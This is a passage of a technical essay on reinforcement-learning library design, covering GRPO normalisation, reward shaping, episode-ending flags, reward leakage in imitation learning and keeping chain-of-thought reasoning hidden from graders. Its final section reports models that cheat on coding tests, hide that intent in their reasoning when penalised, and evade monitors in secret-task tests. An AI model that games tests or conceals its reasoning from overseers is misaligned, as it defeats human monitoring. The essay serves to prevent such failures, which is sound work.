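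Their correction, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It stopped wrong answers from growing longer while preserving the model's accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls both DAPO and Dr. GRPO heuristics that only partly remove the length bias.

Removing the division by the standard deviation is more debatable. If a group of eight replies to a dangerous request contains seven refusals with reward 1 and one harmful reply with reward 0, GRPO gives the harmful reply an advantage of −2.6, compared with −1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, these become −0.88 and −0.5, so the lone harmful reply stands out less. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias. Lambert points out that such groups can be the hardest cases and may hold a valuable signal, and a developer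 trying to eliminate rare failures might well want that extra weight.

A stronger safety argument against dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it erases differences in severity. Suppose half the replies to one prompt cause a minor harm with a reward of −1, and half the replies to another cause a grave harm with a reward of −100. All other replies get 0. GRPO gives the harmful replies an advantage of −1 in both groups. The hundredfold difference the designers set affects the advantages only when both harms occur in the same group.

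The division also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation but does not rescale a penalty in the loss. Relative to the original reward, the penalty's strength is therefore β times the standard deviation. A user who sets β to 0.1 gets an effective strength of 0.05 for an evenly split group and 0.033 for the group with one harmful reply. Group normalisation and a KL penalty are each reasonable alone, but together they do not maximise reward minus a fixed β times the divergence.

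When a batch does not fit in memory, engineers process it in smaller pieces and add up the gradients. Lambert warns that this memory workaround can reverse the balance between short and long answers. With DAPO's rule, for example, a token's weight then depends on how many other tokens are in the same piece.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

For one kind of objective, a library can offer a mathematical guarantee. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add small bonuses for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles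 around the starting point.

In Klassen's version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point. The agent can repeat this forever and has no reason to reach the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

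$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which the trainer reduces the value of later rewards. In the bicycle example, with γ = 1, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route still add 3 points for a step forward, but they take 3 away for a step back. The round trip costs 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

They proved that this bonus never changes which policies are best. When γ = 1, for example, the bonuses over an episode cancel in pairs and leave only Φ(end) − Φ(start). The agent cannot choose where it starts, so if Φ is zero at the end, the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

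The guarantee requires that the potential depend only on the state and that γ be the same discount factor that the trainer uses. When γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state, where the potential must be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works.

A library can meet most of these conditions for its users by accepting a potential and refusing a ready-made bonus:

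```python
def shaped_reward(reward, potential, state, next_state, ended, discount):
    after = 0.0 if ended else potential(next_state)
    return reward + discount * after - potential(state)
```

The user writes only `potential`, and the trainer supplies everything else. A coding agent that earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass can collect points by breaking and repairing the same test. If the potential is the number of tests that currently pass, breaking a test subtracts the point that repairing it adds. If the agent gives up with nine of ten tests passing, the function subtracts those nine points. This depends on `ended` being correct and on `potential` reading only the state, rather than something outside it, such as a counter of the agent's attempts.

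The guarantee covers only the bonus, so it does not correct a reversed reward. Because a potential cannot change which policy is best, a safety penalty, such as one for deleting files, must go in the reward. Two separate arguments, `reward` for what the agent should achieve and `potential` for hints, would make the designer decide which one they mean.

Potentials are of little use in the simplest form of GRPO, where each completion gets a single score, because the total bonus is the same for every completion to a prompt and subtracting the group's average removes it. Potentials help agents that take many steps and receive credit for each step.

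### Letting the user name the objective

The potential function works as an interface because the user states an intention and the library derives the arithmetic. A library could treat the KL penalty in the same way:

```python
objective = Maximise(
    reward=refusal_grader,
    penalty=0.1 * KL(policy, reference),
    each_reply_counts="equally per token",
)
trainer = Trainer(policy, objective)
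```

This sketch contains no estimator and no placement. The order of the arguments in `KL(policy, reference)` fixes the direction without the words "forward" and "reverse". The last line of the objective makes the user choose how length affects the weight of a reply, instead of inheriting the choice from an averaging function. The library then decides how to calculate the gradient:

| Request | What the library does |
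|---|---|
| KL(policy, reference), replies from the current policy | Puts K1 in the reward |
| The same, replies from an older policy | Applies a correction and records that the gradient is approximate |
| GRPO's published penalty | Puts K3 in the loss, under a separate name |
| K1 in the loss | Refuses, because the penalty has no effect on average |
| K3 in the reward | Refuses, because the penalty can push away from the reference |
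| A strength that is fixed relative to the reward, with GRPO's standard deviation | Refuses, or applies the same division to the penalty |

Refusing K1 in the loss is much easier to justify than refusing β = 0, because a one-line proof shows that K1's average effect there is zero, and nobody who asks for a penalty wants that. The reasons to refuse K3 in the reward are its biased gradient and the collapses that Shah and colleagues saw.

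A library should label K3 in the loss rather than block it, because K3 trains stably and the library could not otherwise reproduce the many published recipes that use it. The label should be a name like `grpo_token_penalty`, which describes only what the code does, rather than `KL(reference, policy)`. Tang and Munos show that for replies of more than one token, the gradient does not match that divergence either, because the policy, not the reference model, writes the text. The gradient also leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

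This kind of interface helps most when another part of the training setup changes. Suppose an engineer speeds up a run by letting an older copy of the policy generate the replies. If the estimator and its placement are separate settings, they stay the same, but the gradient they produce changes. A library that is given the intended objective can choose a new estimator and placement, or stop and report that it has no sound method for that combination.

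An interface that accepts a whole objective is less flexible, so a researcher with a new estimator needs a way around it. Experience with cryptography.io suggests that people lose most of the protection once they use the lower layer. The maintainers can also choose the wrong estimator, but they can check it against the exact answer in the yes-or-no example, where the penalty's gradient must come out at 0.22. The example takes a fraction of a second to run.

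## Episode endings: splitting an ambiguous flag and refusing unsuitable tasks

A trainer with the right reward and formula can still learn the wrong behaviour if it misinterprets why an episode ended. It gets this information from the environment, the simulated task in which an agent acts. For years most researchers connected trainers to environments through Gym, a library from OpenAI. After each action, Gym's `step` function returned the agent's new observation, the reward, a true-or-false value named `done`, and a dictionary of extra information. `done` was true both when a robot had fallen over and when the time limit had run out while the robot was still walking well.

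### What one flag does to the value of the future

Many methods, including PPO, learn a value function v(s), which estimates the total future reward from state s. When the agent moves from s to s′ and earns r, the trainer shifts v(s) towards a target, in which γ is again the discount factor:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task ended in } s' \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out} \end{cases}$$

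Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. A fallen robot will receive no more rewards, so the first line leaves out future rewards. A robot stopped by a time limit would have kept receiving rewards, which v(s′) estimates. *Handling Time Limits*, published by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, shows the common mistake. The code multiplies the future value by `1 - done`, which removes it whether the robot fell or ran out of time. Basic GRPO learns no value function, so it avoids this error.

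Suppose a machine earns 1 point for every step it runs, looks the same at every step, and could run forever. With γ = 0.99, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The engineers stop each episode after 200 steps, only to save time. At the last step the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the faulty code uses 1. The agent cannot see the clock, so one update in 200 pulls the same estimate down, and it settles where

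$$v = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{199}{200} \times v, \qquad v \approx 67$$

If the agent could also overload the machine, earning 80 points but destroying it, running the machine carefully would still be the better choice because it is worth 100. But an agent that has learned a value of 67 for careful running would rate overloading higher.

The same formula applies when a person presses a stop button. If the trainer treats the stop as the end of the task, the agent loses about 99 points of expected reward, which gives it an incentive to avoid being stopped. If the trainer treats the stop like a time limit, the target stays at 100 and the agent loses no expected reward.

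### Experiments with time limits

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues measured the effect of bootstrapping at time limits, using PPO to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

They also built a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, and stopped every episode after three moves. The uncorrected agent always went to the nearest goal. The corrected agent went to the more valuable one, even from squares too far away to reach it within an episode. In a third test, they revisited an earlier finding that training can get worse when a program stores more past experience. On the task they repeated, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference with the correction.

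Some time limits are part of the task, and Pardo and colleagues recommend treating these as real endings and showing the agent how much time remains. Their Hopper agent, when shown the remaining time, learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance and then falling. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give a similar example with a racing car. If the race truly ends after the last lap, the agent may cross the line in a way that would lead to a crash moments later, but if only the recording stops there, the agent learns to drive as though it had to continue. No library can determine which the designers want, because that depends on whether they care what happens after the final step.

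### Why Gym's maintainers broke old code on purpose

Gym already recorded the difference in `TimeLimit.truncated`, an entry in the extra dictionary, but few users knew about it. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly (DQN is a well-known method that learns from values). That tutorial was from Google's TensorFlow Agents library. The *v0.25.0 Release notes* go further and call most deep reinforcement-learning implementations incorrect, but give no count.

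The maintainers replaced `done` with two values. `terminated` is true when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, and `truncated` is true when something outside the task, usually a time limit, stops the episode. `step` now returns five values instead of four, so an old program that expects four values fails with an error on its first step. This change moves the interface from level 3 on Russell's scale, where users must read the documentation, towards level 5.

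The foundation considered less disruptive designs. One was a special `done` value that carried the extra information but otherwise behaved like an ordinary true or false. The maintainers rejected it because old programs would have kept running and ignoring the difference. Google's library returns a discount factor instead of `done`, so a trainer can multiply the future value by that factor. This comes closer to doing the arithmetic for users, but the maintainers thought it had the same weakness. They also wanted Gym to describe tasks without assuming anything about how people solve them.

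The break still needed careful timing. The first version of the pull request (a proposed code change) by arjun-kg (2022) made the five values the default. Another contributor warned that tutorials and university courses would fail for no obvious reason. Version 0.25 therefore kept the old form as the default and printed warnings, and version 0.26 made the new form standard, according to the *v0.26.0 Release Notes*.

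Other projects had to adapt to the change. Developers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that their automated jobs failed with the new version of Stable-Baselines3, a popular training library, unless they installed a compatibility package. They then had to plan a migration for their own users.

Compatibility code can also bring the old fault back. If an old environment supplies no information about time limits, arjun-kg's converter reports every ending as `terminated`. The *v21 to v26 Migration Guide* suggests replacing `done` with `terminated` and setting `truncated` to false in most cases. This is correct for an environment with no time limit of its own, but if the environment counts its own steps and stops at a limit, the change labels every timeout as a real ending.

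In version 0.26, both `terminated` and `truncated` can be true when a robot falls on the same step that time runs out. The old interface could encode only three of the four combinations, according to the *v0.25.2 Release Notes*, and it recorded only the fall. In the GitHub thread *TimeLimit wrapper logic has changed*, a maintainer of Stable-Baselines3 objected that the change would silently break his library. Stable-Baselines3 adds the estimated future value whenever the old time-limit entry is set, so a careless conversion to the old format would credit the fallen robot with rewards it could earn only while standing. Gym's maintainers kept the change because it gives trainers more information. A safe conversion sets the old entry only when `truncated` is true and `terminated` is false.

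### Whether users still merge the two endings

Josh00-Lu (2024) pointed out in *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm* that CleanRL, a library known for short, readable code, still treated termination and truncation alike in PPO. Two other users reported that their tasks had trained much worse in CleanRL than in Stable-Baselines3, and that fixing this closed the gap. CleanRL's maintainer replied that he had once run a comprehensive evaluation and the difference "did not seem to matter". He also said that the fix required extra computation under Gymnasium's design at the time.

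Both sides may be right. With the 1,000-step limit used for the standard simulated robots, the estimate in the machine example would fall from 100 to 91 rather than to 67, and the agent would still choose correctly. The error matters more when episodes are short or most of them reach the limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) supports this, since the correction helped most with Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies that reach the limit more readily.

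Some libraries have also kept the single flag in their defaults or examples. The simulator VMAS added separate `terminated` and `truncated` values in *Terminated/truncated support and Gymnasium wrapper* but left `done` as its default. In *Step function while creating custom environments*, a user of the Ray training library learned that Ray's documentation still showed the single flag by mistake.

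Even a trainer that separates the endings needs the correct final state for v(s′). Programs often run many copies of an environment at once and restart each copy automatically, so the next observation may already belong to a new episode. Gymnasium 1.1 offers three ways to handle restarts, and the *Gymnasium Release Notes* tell authors to declare which one an environment uses. A trainer written for one way could bootstrap from the wrong state under another.

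Splitting the flag did not make the error impossible, because a programmer can still write `done = terminated or truncated` and continue as before. Programmers need that expression anyway to decide when to restart. But the trainer's code now merges the flags explicitly, so a reviewer can search for that line and check how the program uses the result.

### How an episode's length gives away the reward

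Episode endings cause another problem when a program learns without a hand-written reward, either from an expert's demonstrations (imitation learning) or by inferring a reward from people's comparisons (preference learning). Researchers often test these methods on tasks with a known reward, which they hide from the program. But the environment still ends episodes by rules its designers wrote with success or failure in mind, so an episode's length carries information about the hidden reward.

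Two standard exercises show the extent of this. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. In MountainCar, the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, and the episode ends when the car reaches the top. Suppose the learned reward is useless and gives every action the same number.

| Reward for every step | CartPole | MountainCar |
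|---|---|---|
| +1 | Balances the pole as long as possible, **as intended** | Stays away from the top |
| −1 | Drops the pole at once | Reaches the top as fast as possible, **as intended** |

A method can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, which is a single bit. This is the main reason to distrust such tests, according to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods. A researcher could conclude that a method had learned what people want when it had learned only that episodes should be long.

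Some methods have the right reward sign built in. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to judge whether an action came from the expert. A common reward for the agent is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action was the expert's. This reward is always positive, so every extra step increases the agent's total reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) fixed D at 0.5 for every action, without training the discriminator or using demonstrations. On the Hopper task, the agent still reached a reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. Falling ends the episode in Hopper, so a constant reward of 0.69 per step is enough to teach the agent to stay upright.

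The same bias does harm on a task that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert that reaches a goal in two steps. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 1.8 under GAIL's reward, while a route that goes back once and repeats the first step earns about 2.4, so the agent does better by delaying. In a test with a simulated robot arm, GAIL's usual reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. The alternative reward, log D, causes the opposite problem. It is always negative, so the agent does better by ending episodes early. The diagnostic suite *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tasks that isolate these biases.

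Amanda Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, found the leak in harder tasks, where agents navigated two- and three-dimensional mazes from images. When she removed the part of the training loss that uses demonstrations, the network predicted the same negative reward for everything. Agents trained on this reward learned the mazes quickly, while the ordinary method with demonstrations failed. The constant reward did not work in a maze where both the goal and a pool of lava ended the episode, because neither a positive nor a negative constant reward favours one ending over the other. Dsouza also tried rewards that stayed constant from the start and could not reproduce the Hopper effect on her tasks, so the size of the leak depends on the method and the task.

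Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by having the discriminator learn a reward for what follows the ending instead of assuming that reward is zero. Imitation's maintainers accept that this makes comparisons between methods fairer, but point out that every method can still exploit the information leaked by the ending.

Making all episodes the same length closes this leak. If CartPole continues for 500 steps even after the pole has fallen, a constant reward of 0.69 per step adds up to about 347 whatever the agent does. In the ordinary version, an agent that drops the pole after 20 steps earns only about 14. With equal lengths, the agent has to learn from the demonstrations that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

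### The imitation library's refusal

The project's paper, *imitation* (2022), only advises researchers to avoid tasks of varying length, but the library's code enforces this advice. According to the reference page for the library's base classes, a trainer raises an error by default if it detects episodes of different lengths during training. The check covers GAIL, the related method AIRL, and deep reinforcement learning from human preferences. A user who wants to continue must set `allow_variable_horizon=True`.

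Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each situation, and DAgger also asks the expert to label new situations as they arise. Both learn from individual actions rather than whole episodes, so they cannot exploit an episode's length. The exemption spares users of these methods an irrelevant error. If everyone saw the error, users would learn to add the override to every script, including the few where the error matters.

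The maintainers explain the leak plainly and cite evidence for it, so users can judge whether the argument applies to their own task. They also quote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), which removed varying episode lengths so that, for the agent, "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do". The maintainers list three situations in which overriding the check may be right: a researcher wants to study the bias itself, a developer wants to test that the code still runs on tasks with varying episode lengths, or the task's ending is trivial compared with the behaviour being taught. An example of the third is a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if the robot falls over. Even then, they ask researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

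The override's name also helps, because a colleague who reads `allow_variable_horizon=True` in a script can see which condition the author accepted and look it up. A general switch such as `skip_checks=True` would be much less informative, and it would also turn off any check the maintainers added later. Users can also avoid the override by using seals, a sister project that offers fixed-length versions of common tasks.

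A task of varying length can be sensible to train on, unlike a KL penalty whose estimator cancels out on average, so a refusal without an override would have been too strict. Refusing to run with the KL penalty switched off would have been hard to justify on the many tasks where that is a matter of preference. The horizon check falls between these two KL cases. The program can measure whether a task's length varies, and the harm is well documented, but only the user can recognise the exceptions.

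### What the check costs and what it misses

Imitation's maintainers acknowledge that tasks of varying length usually train faster, because the program wastes no time on situations where the outcome is already settled. Dsouza notes that once an agent has reached its goal in a fixed-length maze, it is unclear what it should do for the remaining steps. On AI Stack Exchange, under *why could there be information leak if we do not use fixed horizons*, a user objected that their environment could not have a fixed length. Another user suggested a tool from seals that extends every episode to a chosen maximum, which works only if such a maximum exists.

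The check can also react late. An untrained agent in MountainCar rarely reaches the top, so its first episodes may all run to the time limit and have the same length. The trainer would then report nothing until the agent first succeeded. Equal lengths also do not rule out other leaks. Dsouza mentions that some environments record the agent's success or failure in the extra dictionary, which a program could also exploit.

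There is little sign of organised opposition. *HumanCompatibleAI/imitation issues and pull requests*, on Ecosyste.ms, lists 100 consecutive entries from the project's tracker, and none of their titles is a request to remove the check. This is weak evidence that users are content, because anyone who disagrees can set the override in a few seconds instead of complaining. One entry, filed as a bug, concerns a "robust termination condition" for episodes of equal length. Another repairs a tutorial's link to the explanation. The reference page still gives an older address for that explanation, which is a more practical concern than opposition because a refusal won't persuade users who struggle to find the reasons for it.

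When the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory adapted the library's code for its own use, it retained both the check and its default in its *base module*, whereas a warning in a manual would have been easier to leave out.

Imitation's source code for *preference comparisons* contains several smaller refusals. For example, if a program starts a new round of training before collecting the results of the last one, it gets an error that gives the number of uncollected steps and names the function to call. These errors need no override, because nobody has a good reason to continue.

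The same file may also be missing a refusal. The trainer cuts episodes into fragments of fixed length for people to compare. It stops with an error if every episode is too short, but if only some are, it discards them and logs a message. In a task that ends when the robot falls, the shortest episodes are the worst failures, so the people meant to teach the program what is bad never see them. The horizon check normally prevents this as a side effect. A user who sets `allow_variable_horizon=True` for one of the documented reasons loses that protection too, and the override's description mentions only the leak.

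## Keeping the model's reasoning out of the grader's view

Most current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers search this reasoning for signs of cheating, and some have a rule against rewarding or penalising what it contains. This rule is a safety objective, and it holds only if the training code keeps the reasoning away from the graders. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported training runs in which the code had mistakenly let graders see the reasoning.

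### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning and caught them subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. When OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed such misbehaviour, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

GRPO's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose four completions of a coding task all cheat by returning the outputs that the known tests expect, but only two mention this in their reasoning. A grader that receives only the code accepts all four, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. A grader that also receives the reasoning may reject the two that mention the cheating. Those two then have an advantage of −1 and the other two +1, so training makes silent cheating more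 probable. An honest solution would also avoid the penalty, but on a hard task the model can much more easily leave the cheating out of its reasoning than solve the problem.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz states the general rule that developers should train a model on the result they want, and never on the signal they use to detect misbehavior.

### Accidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

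The clearest measurement of the damage comes from a small Google training run that produced no production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks (solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

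An engineer tracking only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase fairly measures the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so ordinary training does not seem to explain the change. The comparison rests on only two small runs, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

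Anthropic's accident affected models that people use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases, that code included preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

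Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. Anthropic reads this as a modest but notable gain in the model's ability to control what its reasoning reveals. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic reports no run without the error. In another test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it has little bearing on whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

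In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research lists two earlier lapses. A separate technical error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. The Opus 4 case is hard to call a silent fault, since the code may not have broken any stated objective.

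Redwood Research guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any team could make this mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. It estimates that somebody could have noticed the problem in the 4.6 models with a few hours of work, and that a process to catch faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls this wild speculation. It also points out that Anthropic's risk assessments did not depend much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority.

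The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, citing as evidence how openly those models describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident soon afterwards, so the models' frank reasoning had not been good evidence that no grader was reading it.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training exposes a model's reasoning to a grader, and used it to scan past runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines what the scan found. Language-model graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

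OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well a monitor can follow the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that measure unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the reasoning and found no change in the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

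Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news had raised. The remaining concern is about small effects. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the model's reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If two such graders disagree 3% of the time, this comparison cannot rule out that access changes 1% of the scores.

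Redwood gives an example of such an effect. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it without changing its reasoning on other subjects, so the general measure would stay the same. Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that training suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

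In this example, the grader's reaction would affect 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all episodes. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times too high, 0.015%, and argues that even that small a share of a huge training run might exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because only OpenAI knows the size of the run.

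### Stating the rule as non-interference

"Do not grade the reasoning" is too vague for a program to check. Write r(x, c, a) for the reward that a completion earns when the prompt is x, the reasoning is c and the answer is a. The rule then becomes

$$r(x, c, a) = r(x, c', a) \qquad \text{for all } x,\ a,\ c \text{ and } c'$$

Changing only the model's reasoning must not change the reward. Computer-security researchers call this kind of property non-interference. A program has it if its secret inputs do not affect its public outputs. If the grader is a language model that samples its verdicts, its scores can vary even when its input is the same, so the requirement is that changing the reasoning must not change the probability of any score.

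Non-interference does not exempt the reasoning from training. For a completion with advantage A, the trainer uses the gradient

$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(c, a \mid x) = A\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) + A\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, c)$$

The first term on the right changes the reasoning even when the grader has read only the answer. It makes reasoning that tends to lead to good answers more probable, which is how reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason. The rule forbids only different rewards for two completions that give the same answer.

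The definition also covers leaks that involve no reading. A penalty on the total number of tokens depends on the reasoning, because the reasoning often makes up most of the completion. A time limit on scoring can also make the reward depend on the reasoning. The default reward code in verl, a training library from ByteDance, has an optional time limit for each scoring call and gives a reward of 0 when a call exceeds it. According to a comment in the code, long, degenerate outputs can slow down pattern matching enough to trigger this. If the scoring function searches the whole response, a correct answer can therefore get a reward of 0 because the reasoning rambled.

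### What three libraries give to reward functions

Hugging Face's TRL does not hide the model's reasoning from graders. Its GRPO trainer passes whole completions to each reward function, and the documentation lists their token IDs and the trainer's state among the other inputs. One example reward function in the documentation checks that a completion consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, so the function must receive both.

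Another example reward function searches the completion for LaTeX `\boxed{}` commands and grades the first answer it finds. If the correct answer is 2, and a reasoning model boxes a tentative 2 in its reasoning before giving 3 as its final answer, the function returns the full reward. Nothing in the log would show that it had graded the reasoning or accepted a wrong answer. Hugging Face wrote the example for plain text, but anyone who trains a reasoning model could easily copy it.

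TRL does include a safer function, `reasoning_accuracy_reward`, but users have to know about it and choose it. In an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the function receives the marker that closes the reasoning and gives a reward of 0 to a completion that has the right answer in its reasoning but no final answer.

In verl, the default code converts the whole response to text and passes it to the scoring function as `solution_str`, a name that suggests it holds only the solution. The conversion also drops special tokens, so if a model marks its reasoning with them, the function receives text with nothing to separate the reasoning from the answer. verl's *Reward Loop* shows that custom functions take the same four arguments: the data source, `solution_str`, the correct answer and extra information. However, the default code can print a few responses from each data source next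 to their scores. The printout shows the text that the scoring function received, so an engineer who reads it can spot the reasoning.

Prime Intellect's *Reference* for its verifiers library covers version 0, which the company has deprecated. In that version, a reward function can take the completion, the prompt, the correct answer, a parser and a `state` object as arguments. The basic parser returns the text unchanged, while `ThinkParser` returns only what follows the reasoning. The library's response type has separate fields for content and reasoning, which is a good basis for keeping them apart. But `state` contains the full record of the episode, including the original responses, so any reward function that takes `state` can also access the reasoning. An example of version 1 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also passes `state` to its reward function.

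| Library | What a reward function can read | How a user can leave the reasoning out |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | The whole completion, as text and as token numbers | Choose `reasoning_accuracy_reward`, or cut the text in each function |
| verl | The whole response, named `solution_str` | Cut the text in each function, if the markers survive |
| verifiers, version 0 | The completion, and the full record through `state` | Use `ThinkParser` and do not ask for `state` |

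These defaults suit users who care only about right answers. A team that forbids grading the reasoning has to implement that rule again in every reward function, which Redwood suspects is the case at Anthropic.

### A transcript type that withholds the reasoning

A library could implement the rule once, by splitting each completion before any grader runs and passing on only the answer:

```python
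from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class GraderView:
    prompt: str
    answer: str

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Transcript:
    prompt: str
    reasoning: str
    answer: str

    @classmethod
    def from_text(cls, prompt: str, text: str, end_marker: str):
        reasoning, _, answer = text.partition(end_marker)
        return cls(prompt, reasoning, answer)

    def for_grader(self) -> GraderView:
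        return GraderView(self.prompt, self.answer)
```

The trainer keeps the `Transcript` and gives graders a `GraderView`, which has no `reasoning` field. A grader that tries to read `view.reasoning` therefore stops with an error. Hiding the field inside a single class would be weaker, since Python has no truly private fields.

When a completion has no end marker, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, `partition` puts the whole text in the first slot, so the sketch treats it all as reasoning and the answer is empty. If an engineer configures the wrong marker, every answer is empty and the average reward falls to that of a blank reply, which is hard to miss. Python's similar `rpartition` puts unsplit text in the last slot, so the same mistake would send all the reasoning to the grader while the rewards looked normal. However, `partition` cuts at the first marker,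 so a second block of reasoning later in the completion would count as part of the answer. A library should stop, or at least record the event, when the marker occurs twice.

Agent transcripts need a longer type because they alternate between reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. Earlier reasoning can also reappear in a later prompt. In verifiers, the `preserve_all_thinking` setting, which Prime Intellect says is off by default, keeps the reasoning from every past turn in the prompt. A library that cleaned only the completion would then leak that reasoning to the grader through the prompt.

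Introducing such a type would break existing reward functions, and a library should make them fail visibly. If TRL kept the argument name `completions` but filled it with answers alone, old functions would still run but would score different text. If it instead passed an argument called `answers`, a function that required `completions` would stop with an error at its first call, much as old programs did when Gym's `step` began returning five values.

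### Labels that follow the text

A transcript type protects only the path through `for_grader`. Engineers also copy text into logs, summaries and instructions for grading models, and one of these copies may end up in front of a grader. Label tracking deals with this by marking each piece of text with its origin and carrying the mark along whenever a program combines pieces:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True, repr=False)
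class Text:
    value: str
    from_reasoning: bool

    def __add__(self, other: "Text") -> "Text":
        return Text(self.value + other.value,
                    self.from_reasoning or other.from_reasoning)

    def __str__(self) -> str:
        raise TypeError("use for_grader() to get plain text")

    def for_grader(self) -> str:
        if self.from_reasoning:
            raise ValueError("this text contains reasoning")
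        return self.value
```

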